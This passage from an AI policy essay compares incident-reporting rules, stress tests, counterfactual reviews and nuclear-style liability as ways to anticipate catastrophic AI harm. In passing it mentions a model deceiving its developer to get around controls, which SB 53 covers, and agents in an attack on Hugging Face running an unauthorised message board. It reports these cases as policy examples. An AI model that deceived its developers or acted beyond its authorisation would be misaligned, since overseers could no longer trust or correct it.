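Counting near misses helps in cases like Moltbook, where researchers got into the database in under three minutes and found about 1.5 million access tokens. A criminal could have used those tokens to do far more damage than anyone recorded. The ricin case shows a weakness in the criteria, which discard an event if nobody has confirmed that AI played a part. Investigators may not know whether it did until long after they need to act.

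The test is small, Gomez and colleagues chose the cases themselves, and they did not measure how many false alarms the criteria would produce across thousands of ordinary incidents. A precursor trigger works only for disasters that follow the precursor. If 90% of possible disasters begin with a loss of control, and 1 in 1,000 such losses ends in disaster, the trigger would almost always give a warning before a disaster of that kind but none before the other 10%.

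Capability tests can give a warning even earlier. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, describes "tripwires" that governments and companies would agree on before any model reaches them. If tests showed that a model could give a terrorist useful advice on weapons, its developer could release it only after making sure that a determined person could not get that advice. People can agree on such rules even if they disagree about when a dangerous capability will appear.

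A trigger also needs someone with the duty and power to respond. In 1988 a self-copying program written by a student, Robert Morris, infected between 5% and 10% of the machines on the internet within a day. Bommasani and colleagues recount that a court convicted him, but many of the weaknesses he had exposed remained. The warnings before the Washington air collision also led to no action.

### What current rules count

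In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, which replaced the approach he had vetoed in SB 1047. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), describes it as much narrower. The law requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents".

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version passed in June 2025 would have covered stolen weights and failed controls if they showed an increased risk of mass harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law, and its final definition of an incident largely follows California's.

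| Rules | What a developer must report | Deadline | Do near misses count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Theft of weights or loss of control that injures or kills someone; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Only in the case of deception |
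| New York's RAISE Act | Largely the same events | 72 hours | Largely as in California |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights | 2 to 15 days, depending on the event | Some security breaches count; other near misses may require the developer to review its own safety framework |

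The EU code is voluntary, although it helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. Gomez and colleagues point out that the "single incident" wording leaves no way to add up smaller events with the same cause, which EU rules require banks to do. They also found no binding AI rules that require developers to report near misses in general.

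Nobody died in July's attack on Hugging Face, so under California's definition it would probably count as an incident only if the agents' unauthorised message board amounted to deceiving OpenAI and showed a greater risk of catastrophe. The EU code's wording on security breaches fits the attack more easily. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) states in its findings that authorities need prompt reports to learn about emerging risks, but most of the law's definition covers harm that has already happened.

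### Stress tests

A stress test checks whether a system would survive a particular disaster, without estimating how likely the disaster is. This avoids the problem that led the Basel Committee to abandon banks' own models of operational losses. In 2009 the US Federal Reserve tested whether the 19 largest banks could survive a recession worse than most forecasters expected, and found that ten needed about $75 billion more capital in total. After Fukushima, European regulators examined how each nuclear plant would cope if it lost all power and cooling, whatever the cause.

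The same approach would suit hospitals, banks and power companies that depend on AI. A regulator could require each to show that it could keep operating for a week after its main model provider failed or an AI agent got into its network. The result would be useful even if an ordinary hacker or a faulty update caused the eventual disruption.

A stress test's usefulness depends on its scenario. The Federal Reserve's harsh scenario assumed average unemployment of 8.9% in 2009, but it was actually 9.3%. AI scenarios are harder to write because there are few past disasters to adapt, and companies may press for mild ones. Regulators could partly avoid these problems by specifying that a service is lost without specifying the cause, as they did for nuclear plants.

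### Reviews that ask how an event could have been worse

Most incident reviews focus on preventing a recurrence. Reviewers can also ask what small change would have turned the incident into a disaster, as Lloyd's of London and the risk modelling company RMS recommended in a 2017 report.

The WannaCry malware shows what such a review could have found. In May 2017 it spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. A researcher stopped most of the spread within hours by registering a web address that turned out to make the program shut itself down. Reviewers could have asked what would happen if the next program could not be shut down this way. About six weeks later NotPetya exploited the same Windows flaw, and nobody could switch it off remotely.

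Someone can always imagine a worse outcome, so these reviews need limits. Reviewers could change one fact at a time and estimate how likely each change was, which would make the reviews more like nuclear precursor analysis. Even without reliable probabilities, they could identify which safeguard had worked only by luck. AI developers would have to share enough detail for outsiders to conduct these reviews.

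### Liability on the nuclear model

A company that had to pay for the harm it caused would have a reason to consider extreme losses before regulators did, but only up to the value of the company. Suppose a developer can pay at most $10 billion, and losses follow a power law from $1 million up to a maximum of $100 trillion. The share of expected harm that the developer could not pay for would be less than 1% if the tail index were 1.5, but about a quarter if the index were 1.1.

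*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a remedy modelled on American nuclear law. Developers of the most advanced AI models would be solely liable, up to a fixed limit, for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. No one would have to prove negligence, and developers would have to buy insurance. Trout expects insurers to study the causes of accidents, monitor their customers and press for stricter rules, and does not present liability as a substitute for regulation.

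In the nuclear system, the operator of each site buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all US reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, or roughly $16 billion in total. Each owner therefore has a reason to care about safety at the other plants.

A pool for AI would have far fewer members. If it had five, each would have to contribute more than $3 billion to match the nuclear total, and a flaw shared by several models could expose more than one developer to claims at the same time. The pool's limit also leaves the largest losses uncovered. Fukushima cost about ten times as much as the American pool could pay, and US law leaves Congress to decide how to compensate victims for damage above the limit.
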